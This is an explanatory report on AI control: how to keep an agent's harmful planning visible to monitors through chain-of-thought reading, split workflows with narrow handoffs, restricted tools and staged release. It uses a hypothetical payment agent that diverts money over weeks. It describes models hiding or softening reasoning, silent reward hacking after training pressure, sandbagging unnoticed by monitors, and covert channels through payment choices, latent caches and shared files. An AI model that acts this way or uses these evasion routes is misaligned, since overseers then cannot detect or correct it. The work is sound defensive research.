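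The inequality D > C would predict this result if smaller models have a lower C and so have to put more of the same task into text. But the experiment did not isolate depth, and longer text also gives a monitor more chances to notice something, whether or not the model needed to write it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was far from the trend. OpenAI measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off might be worse in a less familiar job. Slower answers might also matter for some deployments, though probably not for one that pays bills once a week.

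Getting more text only when something needs a closer look saves compute. OpenAI's researchers asked follow-up questions after the model had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, with its original reasoning still in the prompt. This improved monitorability, especially when the model's original reasoning was brief. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the new chain of thought, apparently because the replies revealed less than the reasoning that led to them. These results are preliminary, and they depend on the follow-up reasoning being at least partly candid.

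Better text helps little if the monitor misreads it. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* describes existing monitoring benchmarks as saturated because ordinary language models can often find the misbehaviour just by reading. It sets five harder tasks, including recognising when a model is flattering a user and estimating how much its answers would vary if it had to stop reasoning and answer at once. Standard language-model monitors generalised poorly across these tasks, while methods trained on data for each task did well. A general-purpose monitor that scores highly on public benchmarks might therefore still miss signs specific to payment schedules.

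### How well models can control what they write

Models could also become harder to read by getting better at shaping their own reasoning. To measure this ability, called chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, OpenAI built CoT-Control, a suite of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of reasoning chains that follow the instruction.

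In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions to control their chains of thought. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In one small open model trained on mathematics, the score dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models they were being monitored raised the scores slightly.

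The low scores did not hold for every leading model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, and that nobody knew because Google released it before CoT-Control existed. OpenAI's own models then changed quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of them on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

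| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison holds chain length constant because longer chains are harder to control. The increase appeared in all three question sets OpenAI used and in all eight kinds of instruction.

Two of OpenAI's published examples illustrate different kinds of control. In one, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It complied, but a reader could still follow every step of the calculation, since changing the style of the text leaves necessary working visible. In the other, Astra had to identify an official from a nickname while thinking about something other than the question. It described a quiet room with a desk and a mug and still gave the right answer. An instruction to leave out the subject altogether is easiest to follow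 when, as here, the task needs only a remembered fact and no written working.

OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found in the small open model. OpenAI was fairly confident that the cause was not significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that it was not architecture. It found a correlation between controllability and the ability to work without a chain of thought. A designer who treats low controllability and the need for a chain of thought as independent safeguards could be badly wrong, since one model may get better at both reasoning silently and controlling the text it still writes.

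The AI Security Institute tested a more relevant skill, leaving specified content out of the reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models with explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

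Very long reasoning therefore gives some protection, but a plan that needs text may not need much of it. A twelve-week payment schedule might fit into 1,000 tokens, the length at which Astra followed most of its instructions. A designer cannot assume that a plan with D only slightly greater than C will produce reasoning long enough to be hard for models to control.

### What the tests found in GPT-6 Astra

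OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without instructing it to hide anything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains grew longer. OpenAI traced most of the gap to shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence, and to chains that were empty or nearly empty. It attributed this to Astra having both less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

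More reasoning would help with chains of thought that are too short, but OpenAI found other problems that extra length did not solve. On a test of health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. The gap between Astra and Sol on this test persisted even in longer chains. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more explicitly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI did not consider Astra's wording evidence of deliberate concealment, but it creates the same difficulty for a monitor whether or not it is deliberate.

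Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse. OpenAI reviewed some results by hand and found that the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation, so small differences on a single test are weak evidence.

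The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI has also seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

One experiment supports that last statement particularly well. OpenAI gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem to solve at the same time. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not solve them without writing out its working. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the extra work. If Astra had learned to hide its working in innocent text, it would have produced correct answers without the monitor detecting any mathematics.

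This is some of the best evidence that necessary text stays visible, but the monitor only had to detect mathematics in a software task, where it was plainly out of place. The payment agent's harmful calculation would involve the same suppliers, dates and balances as its legitimate work. A monitor would have to detect that the calculation served the wrong purpose, which is considerably harder than detecting the calculation itself.

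A model might also behave differently in a readability test than it does at work. OpenAI asked Astra to be either more or less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks. Astra could make its cheating harder to see, but seemed unable to make it easier to see than usual. This is weak evidence that models can't inflate their test scores, but their text could still become less revealing after the test.

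### When training penalises the text

Training can remove warning signs from a chain of thought without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

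In the results Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change.

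The 61% fall could be misleading. If the solution features track hacks closely, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. By this rough calculation, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model may therefore have kept mentioning most of its hacks, but in milder language. If so, a monitor that searched for suspicious words would have missed much more than one that followed the model's reasoning.

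OpenAI also had an accident of this kind but concluded that the training probably did not substantially affect monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The two accidents suggest that the damage depends on details of the training, such as how strong the penalty is and how often it applies, but they do not establish how much of this training is safe.

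Developers can also put pressure on the text without grading it. OpenAI noted in its December 2025 study that a length limit can push models to write less, and that models may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers. A company could easily create such pressure when adapting a model to its own work. For instance, if it trained the payment agent to trigger fewer of the monitor's alarms, the number of alarms might fall because the agent had stopped stealing or because it had stopped writing about the theft.

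### Testing the payment agent's text

The company could adapt the hint experiment to its own deployment. Testers would add a harmless preference to the files, such as a note that favours one supplier for no business reason. In an easy version, the note would name the supplier. In a harder version, the agent would have to forecast several weeks of balances to work out which supplier the note favoured. The testers would compare many schedules made with and without the note to measure how much it affected the payments. They would then ask a monitor that saw only the reasoning whether anything other than due dates and available cash had influenced the schedule.

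The tests should include many honest schedules with equally long forecasts, because a monitor that flags every forecast would be useless. They also need many cases in which the preference clearly affected the result. If the monitor catches all of 30 such cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all of 300, the limit is about 1%. These figures apply only to the model, reasoning setting and type of preference tested.

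Most of what the monitor reads in these tests will be text the agent writes out of habit. To get closer to the text it has to write, testers could keep removing explanatory sentences from a finished chain of thought until any further cut would stop the agent from completing the schedule. They would then give the shortened chain to the monitor. If the monitor can identify the favoured supplier in the full chain but not in the shortened one, its success depends on the agent continuing to write explanations it doesn't need for the task.

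## Splitting the work and letting only text pass between the parts

A company that gives a long task to a single model call lets the model choose where its intermediate results appear in the text. The company can instead divide the task among several model calls, or workers, and let only text pass from one worker to the next in what is called a handoff. Each worker's part needs fewer serial steps than the whole task, so the worker can more easily do it without writing the steps down. But any result that a later worker needs must be written in a handoff.

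### Sixty-four steps, eight at a time

Suppose a plan has 64 dependent steps with no shortcut, and a model can do at most eight of them in one forward pass. The plan then needs at least 64/8 = 8 passes, and each of the first seven has to leave its result as text. The card task can stand in for this plan, with 64 instructions and 60 possible orders of the cards.

A single model would write these seven results somewhere in its chain of thought, perhaps among thousands of other tokens. If eight workers each get eight instructions, the results become seven handoffs, after steps 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 56. The company knows in advance where each handoff will be and that it should contain the order of the cards at that point. Software with the same instructions could check every handoff.

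Splitting the work into eight parts doesn't increase the minimum amount of writing for this model. Its advantage appears when a better model arrives:

| Division of the work | Handoffs | Fewest written results, 8 steps per pass | Fewest written results, 32 steps per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker with 64 steps | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Four workers with 16 steps each | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Eight workers with 8 steps each | 7 | 7 | 7 |
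| 64 workers with 1 step each | 63 | 63 | 63 |

If it worked alone, the better model could do half the plan before writing anything, but a team of eight would still produce seven handoffs. Splitting the work as finely as possible is not always best, however, because a worker with one small step has little to reason about in text, and OpenAI's tests found that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. If a harmful preference enters within a single step, the handoff shows only the result.

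Where the work is split therefore matters more than how many times it is split. A split is useful if an honest plan and a harmful one would have different intermediate results at that point. For the payment agent, a handoff that matches each amount to a recipient and an invoice would reveal more than one that gives only an expected balance.

### Keeping each worker to its own part

The table assumes that each worker sees only its own instructions. If all eight workers saw all 64 instructions, and the model could do 64 steps silently, the last worker could calculate the final order from the beginning and ignore the handoffs. The handoffs would still look correct, but the final order would not depend on them.

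Testers can check for this by replacing the card order in a handoff with a wrong one. In the card task, an error at any point carries through to the end, so the final answer should change every time. If the answer is still correct, some worker is using information that didn't come through the handoff.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, with one Anthropic model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model split each question into subquestions and answered each one in a new context that contained nothing from the earlier conversation. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asked separately when each band formed and got 1996 and 2004. It then answered the original question using the list of subquestions and answers. The researchers compared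 this with an ordinary chain of thought, and with a version in which the model wrote all the subquestions and answers in one context.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

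Most of the increase in the second row came from writing subquestions, and fresh contexts added only about five points. Fresh contexts helped much more against the wrong suggestion, presumably because the model did not see the suggestion while answering the subquestions. The remaining fall of 9.2 points may come from the first and last stages, which still had the original question. Fresh contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in normal conditions, but with the wrong suggestion present, accuracy was about 73%, compared with 65% for an ordinary chain of thought.

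These results come from one model, much older than today's reasoning models, and it had no plan that it needed to hide. A different bias, in which the right answer to every example in the prompt was A, had little effect on any of the three methods.

A model that continues the same conversation can look up the internal numbers it stored at every earlier position. *KVMARK* (2026) points out that after a text handoff, the receiving agent processes the words from its lowest layer, and none of the sender's internal numbers survive. A monitor that reads the handoff and the worker's other inputs has therefore seen all the information the worker has about the job.

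Developers can train a single model to work in this way. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) proposes a method in which the model reasons in fixed-size chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, software clears the context and starts a new one with a short piece of carried-over text, such as the last tokens of the previous chunk. The aim is to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning, which then grows in proportion to the reasoning's length instead of its square. The carried-over text would also be an obvious place for monitors to look. But the training rewards the model for carrying over text that helps it solve the problem, whether or not a person could follow it.

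### How much a handoff can hold

A field with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a field with four options can carry at most 2. The order of the cards has 60 possibilities and needs about 5.9 bits. If all 60 orders are equally likely and the handoff has only one four-option field, the next worker can identify the right order at most 4 times in 60. Three such fields have 64 combinations, just enough to give each order its own.

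The handoff must have enough capacity for the honest work, and any capacity beyond that is available for other purposes. A free-text note of 200 tokens could in theory carry about 3,400 bits, nearly 600 times what the card task needs. A field carries nothing extra if software can calculate the correct value and reject every other one, because the worker then has no choice about what to put in it.

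A long plan can be carried out with small handoffs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, gave each move to a new worker, which saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The worker replied with its move and the resulting position. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3²⁰ possible positions, and specifying one takes only about 32 bits.

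Narrow handoff fields limit how much information workers can pass on unnoticed, but some can still get through because later workers can see the results of earlier workers' actions. Suppose the payment worker chooses which of 20 open invoices to pay, and the next worker sees the result in the accounts. There are over a million possible combinations, so the choice could carry up to 20 bits, even if the official handoff is a single four-option field. If company rules settle 17 of the 20 payments, the three remaining choices can still carry 3 bits a week, or 36 bits over twelve weeks.

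Redwood Research also discusses using a paraphraser, which rewrites text to remove whatever has no clear meaning for people. It could replace an unexplained 20-digit number, which can hold 66 bits of information, with a random one. If the workers perform equally well with the rewritten text, they probably do not depend on anything in the original that people cannot read. Paraphrasing one model's reasoning as it is written takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the text again after each change. A worker with a fresh context has to process the handoff from the beginning anyway, so the extra compute there is mostly for running the paraphraser. Rewording can moderately reduce accuracy, for instance by removing words that express doubt. The company should also keep the original text, because a paraphraser might delete a remark that would have alerted a monitor.

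### Counting hidden depth across memories and messages

Opaque serial depth can describe a whole system of agents as well as a single model. Under Redwood Research's rule, a system whose agents exchange only text has the same depth as one forward pass. The rule covers messages between agents, notes an agent saves for later, and the summary an agent writes when its conversation gets too long to continue. A thousand copies of the 60-layer model from the earlier example would together have a depth of 5,160, the same as one copy.

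The count changes if the workers save or send internal numbers instead of text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a memory that a model can read, process further and write back to without producing text. Each round adds to the hidden computation behind the stored item, so the model's layers, its width and the number of tokens no longer limit the depth of that computation. Counting model calls or writes to memory would give a limit, but probably one too high to be reassuring. With such a memory, the 64-step plan could run through its eight passes without any readable handoffs.

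Redwood Research notes that a looser definition could ignore very slow loops through opaque memory, such as one step per day or week, because fast loops are more worrying. That exception would be a poor fit for the payment agent. A memory that it updates every Friday would qualify, yet twelve updates would be enough for the agent to carry out the twelve-week theft.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how one agent can pass its attention cache, the numbers a transformer stores for earlier tokens, to another agent that runs the same model. At each layer, software joins the first agent's stored numbers to those for the second agent's own prompt, and the second agent continues as if it had processed both. If both are ordinary transformers and the first wrote only text, sharing the cache adds no depth, because information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. But the second agent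 no longer starts with a fresh context. It can use everything the first one read, so a monitor that checks only a short written summary would miss most of what passed between them.

The depth rises steeply if the agents also reason in internal numbers. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LatentMAS that works this way. Each agent does latent reasoning, for up to 80 steps in the experiments, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. If three agents each took 80 steps before a fourth wrote the answer, the longest opaque path would be about 240 forward passes, which is a depth of roughly 1.2 million for the 60-layer model.

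Opaque messages can add a lot of unreadable computation without adding much depth. If a hundred agents each sent one opaque message to another agent, the longest path would be about two passes, but the system would contain a hundred times as much unreadable computation. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text.

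Companies have commercial reasons to replace text handoffs with transfers of models' internal data, and they could make the switch in what looks like a routine speed upgrade. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems they compared it with, used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens, and answered about four times as fast. *KVCOMM* (2025) describes a way to share caches that makes three agents about 6.7 times faster at processing their prompts. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems that pass on attention caches, the internal states of layers, or the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

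The accuracy gains may not come from the content of the caches. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, three Qwen3 models did almost as well with the wrong cache as with the right one, and the difference was reliably below 2.8 percentage points. The content mattered when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. On 500 such questions, Qwen3-8B got every one right in each of three runs with the correct cache from LatentMAS. With a cache that held no relevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing among four options would give.

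The first result matters more to a designer because it shows that a cache can carry private facts to another agent almost perfectly and leave no transcript that people can read. The receiver also answered all 500 questions when the facts were in its prompt as text. Cheng and colleagues caution that this was a check on the test and not a fair comparison of text and caches, so it does not show that text would do as well in a real workflow. Among other ways of sharing caches, passing on the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers achieved about a tenth of the effect, and translating caches between two different models showed no detectable transfer.

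### What splitting costs

There is a theoretical reason to expect text handoffs to reduce accuracy. Let Y be the right answer, X everything the sender knows, and M the message it writes from X. Then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than its sender had. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this to argue that a single model should do at least as well as a team, if both can write the same number of reasoning tokens and the single model makes perfect use of its context. The inequality applies equally to a harmful plan. A later worker can learn about the plan only through what reaches it, so some of the loss in accuracy comes from the same restriction that makes hidden coordination harder.

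The loss in Tran and Kiela's experiments was small. They used four models and two sets of questions that require several facts in a row. With 500 reasoning tokens, a single model averaged 39.0%, and a chain of workers that passed text forward averaged 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the chain averaged 36.4% and the single model 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that neither approach produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. *PACE* (2026) adds that a team can do better than one model when the single model loses track in a long text, or when the job needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

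Splitting can reduce performance far more in tasks that consist of one long sequence. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. On a financial analysis benchmark that divides easily into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game that requires planning in sequence, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. They attribute the loss to coordination, which uses up part of a fixed budget and forces agents to compress what they know into messages.

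This is a problem for a safeguard based on serial demand, because the safeguard is most useful for tasks with many dependent steps, and splitting seems to hurt performance most on those tasks. A larger budget might reduce the loss. The teams were also not strict chains of workers with narrow handoffs, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much performance such a chain would lose.

MAKER shows that a strict chain can work extremely well when the steps are clear. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Earlier attempts by single models had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most. MAKER asked several copies of the model for each move and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If p is the chance that one copy gets a move right, k the required lead and s the number of moves, the chance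 of a perfect run is at least about

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, close to what Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies, requiring a lead of only one vote would almost certainly let through a mistake somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three would get every move right about 99.9% of the time, if the errors were independent. MAKER also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to contain mistakes.

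But the workers in MAKER did no planning. Their prompts already contained the strategy, which makes this a supplied act in the earlier classification. Meyerson and colleagues say they do not know which important problems will be hard to divide into such small steps. They also argue that small, separate tasks would make AI systems easier to audit and make it harder for agents to work together on something harmful, but they tested neither claim. Voting would probably override a single copy's odd choice, but it would help much less if every copy of the model had the same inclination.

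### Splitting the payment agent's work

The company could divide its payment agent's work by task and by week. One worker would match invoices to orders, another would forecast the bank balance, and a third would choose the payments. Every Friday, all three would start with fresh contexts. The handoff from the previous week would contain the balance, the unpaid bills and, for each late payment, one of four reasons. The balance and bills would come directly from the bank and the accounting software, so no worker could alter them. If three payments were late, the reasons could carry 6 bits of information, in addition to whatever the choice of payments reveals.

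This would make it difficult for the workers to follow a detailed theft plan from the first week to the twelfth. A worker in week five would not know why its predecessor had delayed a supplier, unless it could infer the reason from the accounts. But it might not need to know, because each week's worker is a copy of the same model and sees similar records. Each could decide, without any message from the others, to divert whatever seems safe that Friday.

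Dividing the work by function helps more with this problem. The worker that forecasts the balance could pass on one number, such as a minimum of $40,000 to keep in the account, without the bills behind it. The worker that chooses payments would then find it harder to work out which supplier would not be paid in full in week nine if money disappeared now. It would also make worse payment choices whenever the number left out something important, such as a supplier that would accept a late payment.

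None of the experiments on split workflows described here gave the workers a harmful plan and then looked for it in the handoffs, so the safety benefit is untested. The company could test it with the planted notes from the readability tests. It could put a note favouring one supplier into the first week's files, then check whether the preference still affects payments in later weeks and whether a monitor can find it in the handoffs. If the preference persists but the handoffs don't show it, the workers are passing it on through their choice of payments or some other route the company has missed. Repeating the runs without the note would show how many more honest bills the divided system pays late than a single agent does.

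## Designing tools and the release of information

Narrow handoffs limit what one payment worker can pass to the next, but a single tool can undo much of that protection. If a worker can run code, it can use a program to do the dependent steps it could not do silently, without having to write them out.

### A few dozen tokens for ten million steps

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares two ways to check every whole number up to ten million. A model that reasons in words has to write something about each number, so the text gets longer as the range grows. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens regardless of the range.

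Without tools, a plan of ten million steps (D), done ten at a time (C), would leave at least 999,999 intermediate tokens. With a code interpreter, the minimum is the length of the shortest program that does the steps, which may not depend on D. Because D is still greater than C, the model still has to write something, but it may write only a short, ordinary program whose intermediate values nobody sees.

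Models gain far more accuracy from having a program run than from writing it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Accuracy was 17.2% when the models reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it in text, and 48.8% when a computer ran the same program. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar gap on puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves. Twelve models solved 17% to 42% of them with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with tools. Without tools, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on ten-move puzzles to 34% on thirty-move ones, although a simple search program solves such puzzles in under a tenth of a second.

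A test of silent reasoning without tools is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has an interpreter. Opaque serial depth doesn't account for the interpreter either, because Redwood Research does not count a computer that a model reaches through tool calls as part of the AI system. A supplier's depth figure would stay the same after the deployer added an interpreter.

### What three kinds of tool leave to read

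The company could give its payment agent a general interpreter, an interpreter that keeps a detailed log, or a few narrow functions that the company wrote itself.

| Tool | What the agent can compute with it | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| General interpreter | Anything a program can finish in the time allowed | The code and whatever it prints |
| Logged interpreter | The same | The code, its inputs, its calls to other tools, and chosen intermediate values |
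| Narrow functions | Only the company's fixed calculations, one per call | The name, inputs and result of every call |

With a general interpreter, the agent could write a program that forecasts every balance for twelve weeks and prints only the lowest one. That number is the largest sum that could disappear in the first week without leaving a bill unpaid. An honest agent might want the same number to decide how much cash to keep, so the code would look normal.

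Commercial tools already let customers log some of what a model's scripts do. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a service in which Claude writes a script that calls other tools. At each call, the script pauses while the customer's software receives the request, along with a label identifying the script, and sends back the result. The customer can therefore record every call, even though the results go to the script rather than the model. In one example, a script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who overspent, which cuts what the model reads from hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines.

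A record of tool calls does not include the calculations between them. Storing every variable at every step would capture these, but a loop with a million rounds would produce more than anyone could read. A more practical log would store the code, the inputs and any random numbers, so that a reviewer could rerun the program and inspect any value. Even a complete log shows how the agent got a number but not why it wanted it. Monitors in OpenAI's December 2025 tests did much worse without the chain of thought, so a tool log is a useful addition to the agent's reasoning but a poor replacement for it.

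When functions are narrow, the model has to do the steps between calls itself. Suppose a function returns only whether a proposed set of payments would keep the account above zero. The agent would need about five calls to find a margin between $0 and $31,000 to the nearest thousand, halving the range each time. Each call would include a hypothetical payment, and the monitor could see that it matched no bill. If the function accepted only real invoice numbers, the agent could not test hypothetical payments directly.

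A function is narrow only if it restricts its inputs. A function that accepts any database query is close to a general interpreter, because the agent can write queries that do long calculations. Several harmless functions may also together let the agent do something that none of them allows alone.

### State that persists outside the text

An agent can also store intermediate results in files, databases or web pages. As Lin and Xu describe it, each tool call updates an external state, and the model reads back only a small part of it. The state can be far larger than the model's context, yet each update or read takes only a few tokens. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) notes that agents can also change code repositories, cloud services and memory stores, and that the results may feed into later planning.

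Giving each worker a fresh context does not help if the workers share storage that their programs can read and write. The week-one worker could save a table of balances, and the week-two worker could run a program that reads the table and prints one recommended payment. The balances would pass from program to file to program without appearing in either worker's reasoning. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which explains how agents can use code to reach tools through a common standard, recommends saving intermediate results to files and working code as reusable functions. This is sensible engineering, but it can also let a later worker carry out an act by calling a saved function, without having to plan the act itself.

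The interpreter itself may store information between runs. Recent versions of Anthropic's code tool, for example, can keep a program's variables. Each request gets a new container, an isolated space in which code runs, unless the developer reuses an old one, which can last up to 30 days. The payment company should start every worker in a new container and list every place a worker can write to and later read from. It could then compare the contents of those places before and after each run and give the monitor the differences along with the handoff.

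### Writing the whole plan before the data arrives

Developers of plan-then-execute agents control what the model knows when it plans. The agent writes its complete plan before it reads any outside data, and separate software then carries out the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this design against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document for the agent to obey. The plan is fixed before the agent reads these instructions, so they cannot add steps to it.

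In *SPA* (2026), the planner writes a plan in a special-purpose language, and a checker compares it with rules about where information may go. An interpreter then runs the plan but cannot add, remove or reorder steps. The planner cannot keep revising a rejected plan until the checker accepts it.

These systems would produce text useful for exposing harmful planning, although their developers did not design them for that. Before seeing any invoices, the payment agent would have to write a rule such as "pay the oldest bill first, unless the balance would fall below $40,000". A scheme to favour one supplier would have to appear in that rule, or enter later through a step that leaves a judgement to a model. Using plan-first agents this way is an untested proposal.

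Writing the plan in advance makes the agent less flexible. *Kaer* (2026) points out that such a plan has to cover every possible course of events. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the approach as less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where agents repeatedly revise their strategy in response to what they find. As a compromise, *Kaer* proposes letting the agent repair its plan during the task, provided the repaired plan still satisfies all the policies. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers had so far applied the approach only to simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions. Paying suppliers through a few narrow functions is such a setting.

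### Four weeks of payments, with and without the future

Staged release allows more flexibility. The company withholds some facts until the agent has written a decision, then releases the next batch. The agent cannot complete a plan that depends on a fact it does not yet have, however many serial reasoning steps the model can do silently.

The table shows a four-week payment task with an opening balance of $50,000. The agent knows all the bills from the start. In the first version, it also knows all the receipts. In the second, it knows only that receipts for each week after the first will be either the amount in the table or $10,000 less, and it learns which after writing down the previous week's payments. The last two columns give the largest total the agent could have stolen by each week while being certain to pay every genuine bill. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

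| Week | Bills | Receipts | Balance without theft | Safe theft so far, all data at once | Safe theft so far, staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that has all the data can take $30,000 in week one, because the lowest future balance is $30,000. Finding that number needs little serial computation, because a model can do the sums in parallel. The task would need more steps that depend on earlier ones if a payment changed what happened next, for example if a late payment led a supplier to demand cash in advance.

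With staged release, the agent has to allow for low receipts, which would reduce the balance to $10,000 by week four, so it can safely take only $10,000 in week one. If low and normal receipts were equally likely each week, an agent that took $30,000 in week one would have a three in eight chance of still paying every bill. But as the receipts come in, the agent can safely take another $10,000 each week, and by week four it has stolen $40,000 in both versions.

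Staged release therefore slows this theft without preventing it. The delay still helps, because if a reviewer finds the problem after the first written decision, the company loses $10,000 instead of $30,000. But each new balance also shows the agent the combined effect of its earlier steps, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. The company may therefore turn one long plan into a series of short decisions that the agent can make without writing out its reasoning.

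A model can also prepare for several cases at once. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. In this example, three unknown receipts with two possible values each give eight possible futures, and the agent only needs to consider the worst. If each week instead had 12 possible combinations of decision and response, twelve weeks would have nearly nine trillion possible sequences, far too many to prepare for separately. The agent could still prepare for next week's 12, or follow a general rule such as taking whatever is safe.

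Some of this preparation can happen while the model reads. The model may have computed an answer for each possible case before the missing fact arrives, and then only need to select the right one. As with filler tokens, the extra computation can help but does not give the model more layers.

Withholding a fact helps the company most when a harmful plan needs it and the honest work does not. Here both need the receipts. An honest agent that knew them could safely pay $30,000 of week four's bills in week one, but with staged release it could pay only $20,000. If suppliers gave a 2% discount for early payment, that $10,000 difference would cost the company $200. Withholding the receipts would achieve nothing if the agent could find them with another tool.

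### Where to ask for reasoning

Most reasoning models write their chain of thought in a thinking channel, separate from the output that users see. A company can read that channel, if the supplier provides it, or ask the model to explain itself in the output. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares reasoning in the two places across six open and proprietary models. For some models, one or two features, such as checking work or talking to oneself, were enough to tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. The two differed more on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the answer.

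The study also tested whether models could deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew about the monitor, it succeeded in 47% of cases when it reasoned in the output and 8% when it reasoned in the thinking channel, mainly because models reasoning in the output left out explicit statements of their intent. Use of hints was also harder to detect when models reasoned in the output. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the result is a good reason not to treat an explanation in the output as equivalent to the original reasoning.

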